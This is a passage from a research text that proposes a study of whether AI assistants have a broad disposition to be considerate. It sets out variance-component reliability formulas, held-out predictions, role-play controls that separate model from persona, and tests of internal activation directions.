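A decisive study would both compare models and search for a cause. It would test 40 assistants from many developers, along with their base versions where available. Each assistant would face 60 situations in which a reply or action can be more or less considerate, such as a negotiation, a beginner's repeated mistake, or a task involving someone else's files. The researchers would choose the situations in advance, write five wordings of each, and collect ten samples per wording, for 120,000 responses in total.

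None of the situations mentions the trait, and the models never describe themselves, since self-reports have predicted behavior so poorly. Where possible, the researchers score actions directly, such as whether a model checks before deleting a file. They can then divide each score into parts:

score = *μ* + *S* + *W* + *M* + *MS* + *MW* + *e*

Here *μ* is the overall average, and *S* and *W* are the effects that a situation and its wording have on every model. *M* is how far a model's general level differs from that of other models, which is what a broad trait would produce. *MS* is a model's particular reaction to a situation, including any if–then pattern, *MW* is its particular reaction to a wording, and *e* is the variation between samples. With *s* situations, *w* wordings of each and *n* samples of each wording, the reliability of a model's average is

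reliability = *σ*²(*M*) / (*σ*²(*M*) + *σ*²(*MS*)/*s* + *σ*²(*MW*)/(*sw*) + *σ*²(*e*)/(*swn*))

Suppose the variances of *M*, *MS*, *MW* and *e* are 10, 30, 20 and 40. With 30 situations, five wordings per situation and ten samples per wording, the reliability is about 0.90. With one situation it is 0.22, and a million samples per wording would raise it only to 0.23. A study that runs the same few prompts thousands of times can therefore give very precise results but almost no evidence about a broad trait.

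The researchers would estimate *M* and any if–then patterns from 30 of the situations, then publish predictions for the other 30 before running them. These predictions must be more accurate than both the average for each situation and predictions based on a model's general ability, because a more capable model may handle a negotiation or a beginner's mistake more smoothly without being more considerate.

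Every model would then repeat the situations while playing the same set of characters, some kind and some unkind. This step separates a disposition of the model from its assistant persona, and nearly all existing comparisons between models lack it.

To test whether an internal direction causes considerate behavior, researchers could train several assistants from one open base model so that they differ in how considerate they are. Because the assistants start from the same weights, their internal directions should be roughly comparable, unlike those of unrelated models. If a direction causes these differences, each assistant's usual position along it should predict its behavior in situations that weren't used to find the direction. Moving a less considerate assistant to a more considerate one's position should also remove most of the difference between them.

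| Reading | Prediction for models and situations | Prediction for the intervention | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition of the model | Differences between models carry over to new situations and partly remain when all models play the same characters | The change affects behavior as the assistant and in other roles | The differences disappear when the models play other characters |
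| Assistant persona | Differences carry over to new situations in ordinary use but largely disappear in other roles | The change mainly affects the assistant | The differences are just as large in other roles, or the base models already have them |
| Average over simulated characters | Without an assigned character, replies vary widely, and unrelated text changes which kind of speaker appears | The change makes some speakers more likely than others | Replies come from one consistent speaker whatever the unrelated text |
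| Text statistics | Differences depend on wording and fail to predict actions | The change affects trait words but not choices | Predictions hold for new wordings and for actions such as concessions of money |

More than one reading may be partly correct, and the design can show how much each explains. Suppose two assistants differ by 1 point in ordinary use and by 0.2 points, in the same direction, when they play the same characters. Then about a fifth of the difference stays with the model when it plays other roles, and the rest belongs to the persona. If the difference in other roles is indistinguishable from zero, the persona is enough to explain the difference in ordinary use, however stable the assistants are with their users.
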